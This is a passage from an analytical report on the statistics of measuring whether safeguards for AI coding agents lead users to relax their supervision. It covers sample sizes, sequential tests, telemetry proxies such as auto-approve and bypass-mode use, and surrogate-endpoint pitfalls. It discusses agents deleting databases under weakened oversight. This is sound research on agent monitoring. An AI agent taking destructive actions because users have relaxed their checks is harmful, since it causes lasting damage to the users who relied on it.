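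Detecting the compensation can be easier than detecting the remaining benefit. Suppose tests had established that the direct effect is exactly 0.4. An analyst could then compare the incidents in the safeguard group with 0.4 times the incidents in the other group, and would need about 88,000 sessions per group to distinguish a true ratio of 0.8 from 0.4. In practice the direct effect is also uncertain, which increases the number of sessions needed.

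The calculation assumes that the difference between two counts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that RAND's mileage estimates and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo all used this distribution. The approximation is reasonable for the counts in the table but poor when a group has only a few incidents. In that case analysts should calculate the Poisson probabilities directly, as in the earlier example of a product with five incidents a year.

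### Does a larger comparison group help?

Kalra and Paddock assumed that they knew the human death rate exactly, so their figure of 11 billion miles is optimistic. They note that the benchmark changes over time, with the rate falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that a two-sample comparison would take even more driving.

The same shortcut would help with agents. If a company knew its old rate of severe harm exactly, it would need no comparison group and about 440,000 sessions with the safeguard to detect a 20% increase. But 11 incidents are far too few to estimate a rate precisely. Agents also change much faster than cars. If a new model arrives in the same month as the safeguard, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

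Enlarging the comparison group reduces the number of sessions needed in the safeguard group. With ten times as many sessions in the comparison group, the safeguard group would need about 477,000 sessions instead of 807,000. Enlarging the comparison group further would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the safeguard group. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely narrows the confidence interval.

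### Repeated sessions by the same users

Sessions by the same person tend to resemble each other. A developer who gives the agent production credentials today will probably do so tomorrow, so a second session with that developer adds less information than a session with someone new.

The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions per user and *ρ* is the correlation between two sessions by the same user. With 50 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Detecting a doubling therefore takes almost twice as many sessions, or about 87,000 per group.

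For harm this rare, a correlation of 0.02 implies strong clustering. If one of a user's sessions had a severe incident, each of the others would have about a 2% chance of one, almost 40 times the base rate. We don't know the real correlation for severe harm, and 11 episodes are too few to estimate it. Recruiting more users is therefore safer than collecting more sessions from the same ones. With five sessions per user instead of 50, the same correlation would raise the required number of sessions by only 8%.

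This correction applies when a company assigns each user to one group for the whole study. Switching the safeguard on and off at random between sessions would let each user serve as their own comparison, but it is a poor way to measure risk compensation. A user who has stopped reading commands because the safeguard is usually on may not start again in the sessions where it is off, so the comparison could miss part of the change in behaviour.

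### When only some users respond

Many users may not react to a safeguard. If a tenth of them double their risk and the rest do not change, the overall rate ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The study then needs 3.1 million sessions per group, 70 times the 44,000 it would need if every user doubled their risk. The result is the same if only a tenth of the group turns the safeguard on and all of them double their risk.

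This assumes that the responsive tenth had average risk to begin with. The overall ratio depends on their share of the harm. If they already accounted for a third of all severe incidents, doubling their risk would bring the ratio to 1.33, and about 308,000 sessions per group would be enough.

An analyst who can identify these users in advance can study them separately. If their starting risk is average, the comparison needs 44,000 of their sessions per group, drawn from about 440,000 sessions per group overall, a seventh of what the undivided study needs. The analyst has to choose them by something recorded before the safeguard was introduced, such as how often they used auto-approve. Choosing the users who relaxed their supervision afterwards would not work, because nobody can tell which users in the other group would have done the same with the safeguard.

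### What happens when a study is too small

Suppose a company runs a study with 100,000 sessions per group, and the safeguard changes behaviour in a way that raises severe harm by 20%. The expected counts of severe harm are 53 without the safeguard and 64 with it. The gap of 11 is about one standard deviation, so the company would have only about a 17% chance of finding a significant increase (the study's power).

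The sixth study would overstate the increase. At these counts, an estimated increase is significant only if the ratio is above about 1.44. (The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/53.5 + 1/64.2) = 0.185, and e^(1.96 × 0.185) = 1.44.) So if the company finds a significant increase, it will report at least 44% when the true increase is 20%. The significant estimates would average almost 60%.

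In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration of the effect size a Type M (magnitude) error. They recommend estimating it using a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is likely to be too large.

The offset would be exaggerated too. For the same 60% safeguard, a study that reports a ratio of 1.6 would put the offset at 200%, when the true value would be 133%. If several companies ran studies of this size and published only the significant ones, readers would see consistent evidence of an effect almost three times too large.

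A larger sample is the direct remedy. When that isn't possible, the company should publish the estimate with its interval, whether or not the result is significant. If this study happened to estimate the ratio correctly at 1.2, the 95% interval would run from about 0.83 to 1.73. A reader would see that the data fit both a modest fall in harm and a large rise.

### Checking the data as they arrive

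A company that turns on a new safeguard for thousands of users won't want to wait until the end of a study to find out whether severe harm has doubled. But each time it checks the data with an ordinary 5% test, the overall probability of a false alarm rises. With ten equally spaced checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Health agencies have the same problem when they monitor a new vaccine, because they want to know about harm within weeks. They use sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each look so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. With ten looks, the company could require a gap of about 2.56 standard deviations each time instead of 1.96.

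Some sequential tests allow any number of looks at the data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea through a gambler whose winnings measure the evidence. In a simple version with two groups of equal size, each new severe incident is equally likely to come from either group if the safeguard makes no difference. A gambler who suspects that the safeguard has doubled severe harm starts with $1. The money is multiplied by 4/3 whenever an incident comes from the safeguard group and by 2/3 whenever one comes from the other group.

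If there is no effect, the two multipliers average 1 and the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every incident and raise the alarm if the money reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. If harm has doubled, two-thirds of incidents come from the safeguard group, and the money reaches $20 after about 55 incidents on average, or about 34,000 sessions per group. This version can detect only increases in harm.

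The gambler has to choose what size of increase to bet on. If harm has risen by 20%, a gambler who bets on a doubling will tend to lose money and may never raise the alarm. One who bets on a 20% increase will usually raise it, but only after more than 700 incidents. Frequent checks can catch a large increase early, but detecting a small one still takes a lot of data. Alarms also tend to come when chance has pushed the estimate up, so the estimate at that moment is likely to be too high.

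Li and colleagues use this kind of method to decide when a developer has tested an agent enough. They put an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. On SWE-chat, one of the two sources of sessions used to estimate the base rate here, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this probability was below 10%.

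Li and colleagues treated the labels on all those sessions as correct. They also tested a version in which a cheaper model labels every session and the developer checks only some of the labels. That version needed 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions. This could be a good trade for severe harm, because sessions are easy to get from a product's logs and expert reading is slow.

Li and colleagues' method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. They acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. A company could show that its rate of severe incidents is low and still not know how bad the worst one could be.

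### Showing that any increase is small

A company cannot assure users that a safeguard has not led to more harm just by reporting "no significant increase", because a small study can easily miss one. If each group in the study of 100,000 sessions had 53 incidents, the estimated ratio would be 1. But the 95% interval would run from about 0.68 to 1.46, so the study could not rule out an increase of more than 40%.

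A non-inferiority test is the right test here. Before collecting data, the company states the largest increase in severe harm it would accept, called the margin. It can claim success only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. Kalra and Paddock suggest such a test for driverless cars if people would accept ones that drive at most slightly worse than humans.

If the margin is 20% and the safeguard leaves harm unchanged, the company would need about 880,000 sessions per group for an 80% chance of success. If the safeguard reduced harm by 20%, about 200,000 per group would be enough, because the true ratio would be further below the margin. If harm were 100 times rarer, both numbers would again be 100 times larger.

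The company has to set the margin by judgement, because statistics can't determine it. A 20% increase on the base rate is about one extra severe incident per 10,000 sessions, or roughly 100 a month for a product with a million sessions a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the incidents destroy, who bears the loss and what users gain from supervising less. The company should set the margin before it sees the results, since afterwards it could choose one just wide enough to pass.

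## Which logged behaviours stand in for harm, and how much data do they need?

Detecting a 10% rise in severe harm takes about 3.1 million sessions per group, because nearly all sessions end without an incident. Users turn on auto-approve far more often than they lose a database, so a study of auto-approve use needs much less data. A proxy is a frequent, easily measured behaviour that analysts count in place of harm (medical statisticians call it a surrogate). The table lists eight proxies and the term of the harm equation that each one relates to. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops.

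| Proxy | How to compute it | Term of the harm equation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve share | Sessions on auto-approve ÷ all sessions | Going uncaught |
| Sessions started with checks off | Sessions that start with every permission prompt disabled ÷ all sessions | Going uncaught |
| Standing permission rules | Users with a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt ÷ active users | Going uncaught |
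| Approval rate | Prompts the user accepts ÷ prompts the user answers | Going uncaught |
| Breadth of credentials | Sessions in which the agent could change production systems ÷ all sessions | Danger |
| Interruptions | Turns the user cuts short ÷ all turns | Going uncaught |
| Length of unattended work | Time or number of actions per turn | Number of actions, going uncaught |
| Irreversible actions | Actions that nobody can undo ÷ all actions | Lasting damage |

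Most of these measure supervision. Only the breadth of credentials bears directly on how dangerous the agent's actions are.

### What the products record

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 agent products, of which 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent works and 16 let users set boundaries for the agent. Most vendors could therefore compute several of these proxies.

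According to Anthropic's telemetry documentation, Claude Code emits a count whenever a session starts, which gives the denominator for shares of sessions. The documentation also lists a record of each permission decision, which shows whether the action was accepted or rejected and whether the decision came from the user or a saved setting. Analysts need the source of each decision so they can leave automatic acceptances out of the approval rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. Saved settings accept 700 without asking, and the user accepts 291 of the other 300. The approval rate is 291/300, or 97%. Including the automatic acceptances would give 99.1%, and that figure would rise whenever users saved more settings, even if they answered prompts as before.

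OpenAI's Codex keeps similar records. It logs the approval policy and sandbox mode once per session, and the source of each decision to approve or deny an action (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). A company that uses both products could therefore compare its staff's behaviour across them.

Permission logs miss some kinds of supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites developer interviews that identified four kinds: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. For example, a permission log doesn't record that a developer read every changed line afterwards in another program.

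### Auto-approve, disabled checks and standing rules

The fullest published figures on auto-approve come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code supplied whole sessions, because it is Anthropic's own product. The public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, supplied a wider range of agents but only single tool calls, since Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions. (A tool call is one action, such as running a command.)

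Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent. It also notes that new users have to approve every action by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences.

The experienced users may also have preferred auto-approve from the beginning. Anthropic published the figures in February 2026, and they cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may differ from other users. Following the same accounts over time would show how much individuals change, but not whether a safeguard caused the change.

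Anthropic published more usage figures in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, its version of classifier review, would become the default on several plans. The figures come from the vendor and support its own product decision. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which disables all permission prompts and which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. This figure could understate the mode's use because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users who launch the program with certain options can switch to bypass mode partway through a session with a keyboard shortcut.

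The new default also makes the auto-approve share harder to interpret. According to the handbook, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless the user or company has chosen otherwise. If analysts count these sessions as auto-approve, the share will jump when the default changes, even though a second model now reviews many of the actions. Analysts should count sessions with a human reviewer, a model reviewer and no reviewer separately.

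A standing rule lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking again. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by hand for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule equivalent in practice, since a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. In all, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

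The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code permission files from GitHub and also found that developers give the agent broad rights to download web content and to write and delete files without asking. But people who publish their settings may be less careful than those who keep them private.

Standing rules also accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* observes that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's boundaries and that the products have no principled way to narrow them. The share of users with a standing rule will therefore tend to rise whether or not a new safeguard is introduced, so the number of new rules per user each week better measures how users respond to it. Analysts also need to know which mode each session used, because auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

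### Approval rates and rejected plans

Users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to the August announcement. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%, so the rejection rate has more than halved, unless Anthropic counted prompts differently in the two posts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with permission prompts as a sign that many people click through those prompts by reflex. Some of the difference may arise because most commands are harmless and give users little to object to, whereas users can reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. An approval rate alone can't show whether users stop the few dangerous commands.

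Independent data confirm that users often step in at the planning stage. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from the September version of the dataset. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning stage made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

An accepted prompt produces the same log entry whether or not the user read the command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about this in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. These are self-reports, and people may not admit to careless approval or may not notice it.

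### Breadth of credentials

A measure of credential breadth would have picked up the overly broad token at PocketOS before the accident, but it is hard to compute from an agent's log. The log may show that the agent used a key but not everything the key allows, which is usually set in the cloud provider's settings. It may also omit the details of the command. Niemi, in a guide from the software company Elastic, notes that customers have to switch on Claude Code's telemetry and that it redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. To measure breadth, a company would have to match its session logs with its own records of what each key can do.

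The available outside figures are about leaked credentials, which is a different problem. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The scan found Claude Code settings files in 428 packages, and 33 of those files (about one in 13) contained credentials. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restrict their agent's access, but a restriction could range from a single blocked folder to a complete sandbox.

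### Interruptions and unattended work

In Anthropic's February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Auto-approve use and interruptions can rise together because people who no longer approve each step may instead watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32% the user was supplying missing context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. An analyst measuring supervision of risky actions should count interruptions of those actions separately, which takes more data.

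Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns in SWE-chat, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, whereas in SWE-chat the agent paused to ask in only about 3% of turns. The samples are very different. SWE-chat covers only 589 users, and about 16% of its sessions come from the code repository of Entire, which makes the logging tool. It also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

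The two sources' figures are closer for the length of unattended work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds in SWE-chat. Anthropic focuses more on the longest turns. Its 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The 99.9th percentile in SWE-chat was 55 minutes.

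Time is a poor measure of how much an agent does. One of Anthropic's models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would shorten turns even if users supervised as before. Counting actions per turn avoids this problem and comes closer to the first term of the harm equation, but like time, it doesn't show whether the user was watching. In SWE-chat, agents made about nine tool calls for each user prompt.

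### Irreversible actions

Anthropic also had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude classed 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which people usually want sent, so the figure is not a harm rate. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls, so the same rate there would mean roughly one irreversible action per session, compared with one severe episode in about 1,870 sessions.

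Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, and some of the tool calls came from tests rather than real use. Long tasks also count for more in this sample because they contain more tool calls. False alarms would make changes in this measure look smaller too. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, a doubling of the true share of irreversible actions would raise the measured share only from 0.8% to 1.1%.

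Claude labelled 73% of the calls as having some human involvement, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. The overall figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels against data it could inspect, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labelled a call as having human involvement when there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person supervising anything, as when an agent moderates user comments.

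### How much data each proxy needs

For a yes-or-no measure such as whether a session used auto-approve, the variance of one observation is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of sessions that did. With shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two groups, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs:

Sessions per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If auto-approve rises from 20% to 22% of sessions, the two variances are 0.16 and 0.1716, which sum to 0.3316. Dividing by 0.02² gives 829, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 6,500 sessions per group. Detecting the same 10% relative rise in severe harm takes about 470 times as many sessions. The required number depends roughly on the ratio of sessions without the event to sessions with it, which is 4 for auto-approve and almost 1,900 for severe harm.

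The next table applies the formula to the published starting values. The results are illustrations that treat every observation as independent.

| Measure | A 10% relative change | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a hand-made shell rule | 49.5% to 54.5% | 1,600 users |
| Sessions started with checks off | 25% to 27.5% | 4,900 sessions |
| Sessions on auto-approve | 20% to 22% | 6,500 sessions |
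| Turns that users interrupt | 5% to 5.5% | 31,000 turns |
| Prompts that users reject | 3% to 2.7% | 48,000 prompts |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% to 0.88% | 204,000 actions |
| Turns longer than 45 minutes | 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million turns |
| Severe harm | 5.3 to 5.9 per 10,000 sessions | 3.1 million sessions |

The table uses rejected prompts because an approval rate of 97% cannot rise by 10%. It also shows that a proxy has to be common to reduce the data needed by much. Turns longer than 45 minutes are so rare that detecting a change in them takes over a million turns.

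The saving is smaller when the same people contribute many sessions, because users tend to keep their habits. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. If sessions from the same user are as strongly correlated as these answers (about 0.28) and each user contributes 50 sessions, the earlier correction multiplies the sample by 1 + 49 × 0.28 = 14.7. Each group in the auto-approve comparison then needs about 96,000 sessions from about 1,900 users.

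The correlation could be much higher, since a user who saves auto-approve as the default gets it every time. If each user always did the same thing, extra sessions from the same user would add no information, and the study would need 6,500 users per group, or 325,000 sessions at 50 per user. Severe harm would still need far more, at 6.1 million sessions, with the same number of sessions per user and the earlier correlation of 0.02. Anthropic also lets developers share permission settings across an organisation. Where they do, colleagues' sessions will resemble each other too, and the number of teams may matter more than the number of users.

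SWE-chat has about 31 sessions per user. With a correlation of 0.28 between sessions from the same user, its 18,000 sessions carry about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Comparing two equal groups of these sessions would be enough to detect a rise in auto-approve from 20% to about 25%, but not to 22%. Vendors can detect much smaller changes. For a report on expertise in Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of about 1.7 each. A study comparing two groups of 200,000 such sessions could detect a rise in auto-approve from 20% to 20.4%. Severe harm would have to rise by about 42% for the same study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

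A large sample does not correct for behaviour that was already changing. Anthropic reports that the share of users with a hand-made shell rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A before-and-after study over those five weeks would find the full 10% rise in the table even if the safeguard had no effect. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Some of that rise may come from new contributors, because the number of contributing repositories more than tripled between the April and September versions. Randomly assigning who gets the safeguard and comparing the two groups over the same period deals with both problems.

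Companies should also choose their main proxy before they look at the data. If a safeguard changes nothing and a company tests eight independent proxies at the 5% significance level, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one significant change. The real chance would be lower because these behaviours tend to occur together.

### Precise about behaviour, vague about harm

A significant rise in auto-approve shows that users changed their behaviour, but how much harm follows depends on how risky the auto-approved sessions are. Suppose severe harm is three times as common in auto-approved sessions as in others, and the newly auto-approved sessions are as risky as the existing ones. If the auto-approved share rises by 10%, from 20% to 22% of sessions, severe harm rises by about 3%. With the rate in other sessions set to 1, the average rate goes from 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.40 to 0.78 + 0.22 × 3 = 1.44.

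If auto-approved sessions are only half as risky as the others, perhaps because users save the setting for sandboxes, the same shift reduces severe harm by about 1%. Confirming the 3% rise directly would take about 36 million sessions per group. The 13,000 sessions are enough to establish the rise in auto-approve, but they would contain about seven severe incidents, too few to tell which case applies.

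## When does a change in a proxy predict a change in harm?

Use of auto-approve can correlate strongly with severe harm and still be a poor guide to how a new safeguard affects harm, because the correlation compares sessions under existing conditions. The safeguard may make each auto-approved session less dangerous, and the people who start using auto-approve because of it may run different risks from those who already used it. The company needs to know how much harm changes when a safeguard changes the proxy, which a correlation in ordinary logs does not measure.

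Medical researchers have the same problem. Patients may live for years with a disease, so trials often measure blood pressure or tumour size instead of deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the substitute measure on average and improving that measure improves the outcome on average.

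### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate. Under the stricter definition proposed there, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. In practice this comes down to two main criteria:

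1. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
2. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The second criterion is P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*), where *A* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. Tumour shrinkage, for example, fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs has side effects that kill patients whether or not their tumours shrink.

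The criterion is hard to meet even without side effects. Prentice considers comparing screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death. It also has to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they went to screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

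A surrogate's validity also depends on which treatments a trial compares. Prentice points out that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but hardly in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, auto-approve use might be a valid surrogate in a test of two settings pages that differ only in how prominently they display the option. The page can affect harm only by changing who uses auto-approve, so the criterion would hold if the users the page attracts run the same risks as existing users. Auto-approve use is not a valid surrogate in a test of classifier review, because classifier review also affects harm directly by blocking some dangerous actions.

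### A working safeguard breaks the second criterion

Behavioural proxies measure how users respond to a safeguard, but not the damage it prevents or repairs directly. Prentice's second criterion requires sessions with the same amount of supervision to be equally dangerous with and without the safeguard, which is true only if the safeguard has no direct effect on harm.

In the earlier example, severe harm is three times as common in auto-approved sessions as in others. If the rate in other sessions is 1 and auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the average rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8, or by 29%, before counting the safeguard's direct effect. The table adds direct effects of different sizes, assuming that the safeguard cuts harm by the same proportion in all sessions.

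| Direct cut in harm | Average rate before | Average rate after | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.80 | 29% higher |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.62 | 16% higher |
| 22% | 1.4 | 1.40 | None |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.90 | 36% lower |

Auto-approve doubles in every row, so an analyst with only that figure could not tell whether harm had risen by 29% or fallen by 36%.

The earlier formula gives the rate ratio as (1 − *d*) × *k*. A good behavioural proxy can help to estimate *k*, the multiple by which users' behaviour raises harm (about 1.29 here). The proxy contains no information about the direct cut, *d*, so it cannot give the net effect or the offset.

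### Three sources of the surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. They found that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several formal definitions. The directions of the first two effects are therefore not enough to predict the direction of the third.

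VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed how the paradox arises. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents the result as three questions about using a surrogate. Might the treatment also affect the outcome directly, in the opposite direction? Might the surrogate and outcome be associated because they share a common cause (confounding)? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? Answering these questions takes judgement as well as data.

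Changes to agents usually affect harm directly, as well as through the behaviour that the proxy measures. Suppose a vendor adds hourly backups of every database the agent can reach. Users relax, and agents delete 29% more databases. If the share of deletions that cause lasting loss falls from 50% to 10%, lasting losses fall by 74%, because 1.29 × 0.2 = 0.26. The direct effect can also increase harm while the proxy improves. For example, an update might add clearer warnings, so that people review more actions, but also give the agent a token with much broader permissions.

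*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Here, they would be that harm rises with use of auto-approve, that the safeguard does not reduce that use, and that harm at any given level of use is at least as high with the safeguard as without it. A working safeguard violates the last condition because it reduces harm at each level of use.

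Experience plausibly affects both how often users choose auto-approve and how often they suffer severe harm. Anthropic found that experienced users choose auto-approve more often, and they may also keep better backups and grant narrower permissions. In the following invented example, auto-approve doubles the rate of severe harm for both experienced and new users.

| Sessions | Number | Severe incidents | Rate per 10,000 |
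|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, experienced users | 20,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewed, new users | 80,000 | 64 | 8 |
| **All reviewed** | **100,000** | **66** | **6.6** |
| Auto-approved, experienced users | 80,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Auto-approved, new users | 20,000 | 32 | 16 |
| **All auto-approved** | **100,000** | **48** | **4.8** |

Auto-approved sessions look 27% safer overall because most of them belong to experienced users. If every session switched to auto-approve, incidents would rise from 114 to 180, but an analyst using the overall rates would predict a fall to 96.

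Separating the two groups of users reveals the mistake, but analysts can do this only for characteristics they have measured. Meeting Prentice's criteria does not solve the problem, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, because the underlying statistical model leaves out common causes. Online services face a similar problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement could rise in the short term while fewer customers stay in the long term.

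A proxy can also change mainly among users who can't cause severe harm. For example, suppose an agent is used in 90,000 sandbox sessions, where severe harm is impossible, and 10,000 sessions with access to production systems. In the production sessions, severe harm occurs in 20 per 10,000 with review and 60 per 10,000 with auto-approve. A redesign makes the permission prompts easier to read but has no direct effect on harm. Sandbox users start answering the prompts again, and the share of their sessions using auto-approve falls from 40% to 20%. Production engineers find the new prompts reassuring, and their share rises from 20% to 40%.

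Auto-approve falls from 38% to 22% of all sessions, so users appear to have become more careful, but expected severe incidents rise from 28 to 36. An analyst who knew which sessions had production access could avoid this error by analysing them separately. Differences between individuals are harder to find because nobody can observe the same person with and without the safeguard at the same time. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people who are harmed despite a favourable surrogate.

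### The heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing these heartbeats with drugs prevents deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the first phase by March 1989, in which doctors looked for a drug that worked for each patient. Heart monitors showed that the drugs initially suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients entered the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

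Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Researchers had hoped to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 33 of these events occurred with the drugs and 9 with placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

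Extra heartbeats really were associated with sudden death, and the trial included only people whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. The drugs still more than doubled the death rate, so they must have done harm that outweighed any benefit of suppressing the beats. The researchers did not establish how the drugs did this harm. If the researchers had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have appeared to work.

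CAST could detect the harm because deaths were common, at 3% of the placebo group in ten months. At the session study's base rate for coding agents, 750 sessions would contain an average of 0.4 severe incidents. Detecting a ratio of 2.4, as in the final CAST results, would take about 25,000 sessions per group. A company that relied on a proxy because it had only 750 sessions per group would have no comparable way to find out that the proxy was wrong.

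### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, which makes the car easier to control. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without these brakes. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing a prediction of risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour until their risk returns to a level they accept. In this report's terms, the theory predicts an offset of 100%.

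The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes protected them. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, a later review by Evans, reports that the two groups did not differ in overall crash rate but had different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests a net reduction in harm.

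Neither the track tests nor the behavioural data would have predicted this. The tests had shown clear technical advantages, and one analysis of German crash data had predicted 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes if every car had the brakes. The behavioural data alone would have suggested more crashes. The crash count is also a proxy for harm, and here it would have suggested that the brakes' benefit was fully offset. As an invented example, suppose each group has 100 crashes, and a mild crash does 1 unit of harm and a severe one 10. If 20 crashes are severe without the brakes and 10 with them, total harm falls from 280 units to 190, or by 32%.

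Counting crashes can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In Canadian insurance data that Evans cites, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so total claim costs were almost the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

A safety device can change the types of crash that happen without any risk compensation. Evans, a General Motors researcher, used police reports from five US states and found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver behaves as before. Similarly, if agents with a new safeguard have more of one kind of incident, the safeguard itself could be the cause, rather than the agents taking more risks.

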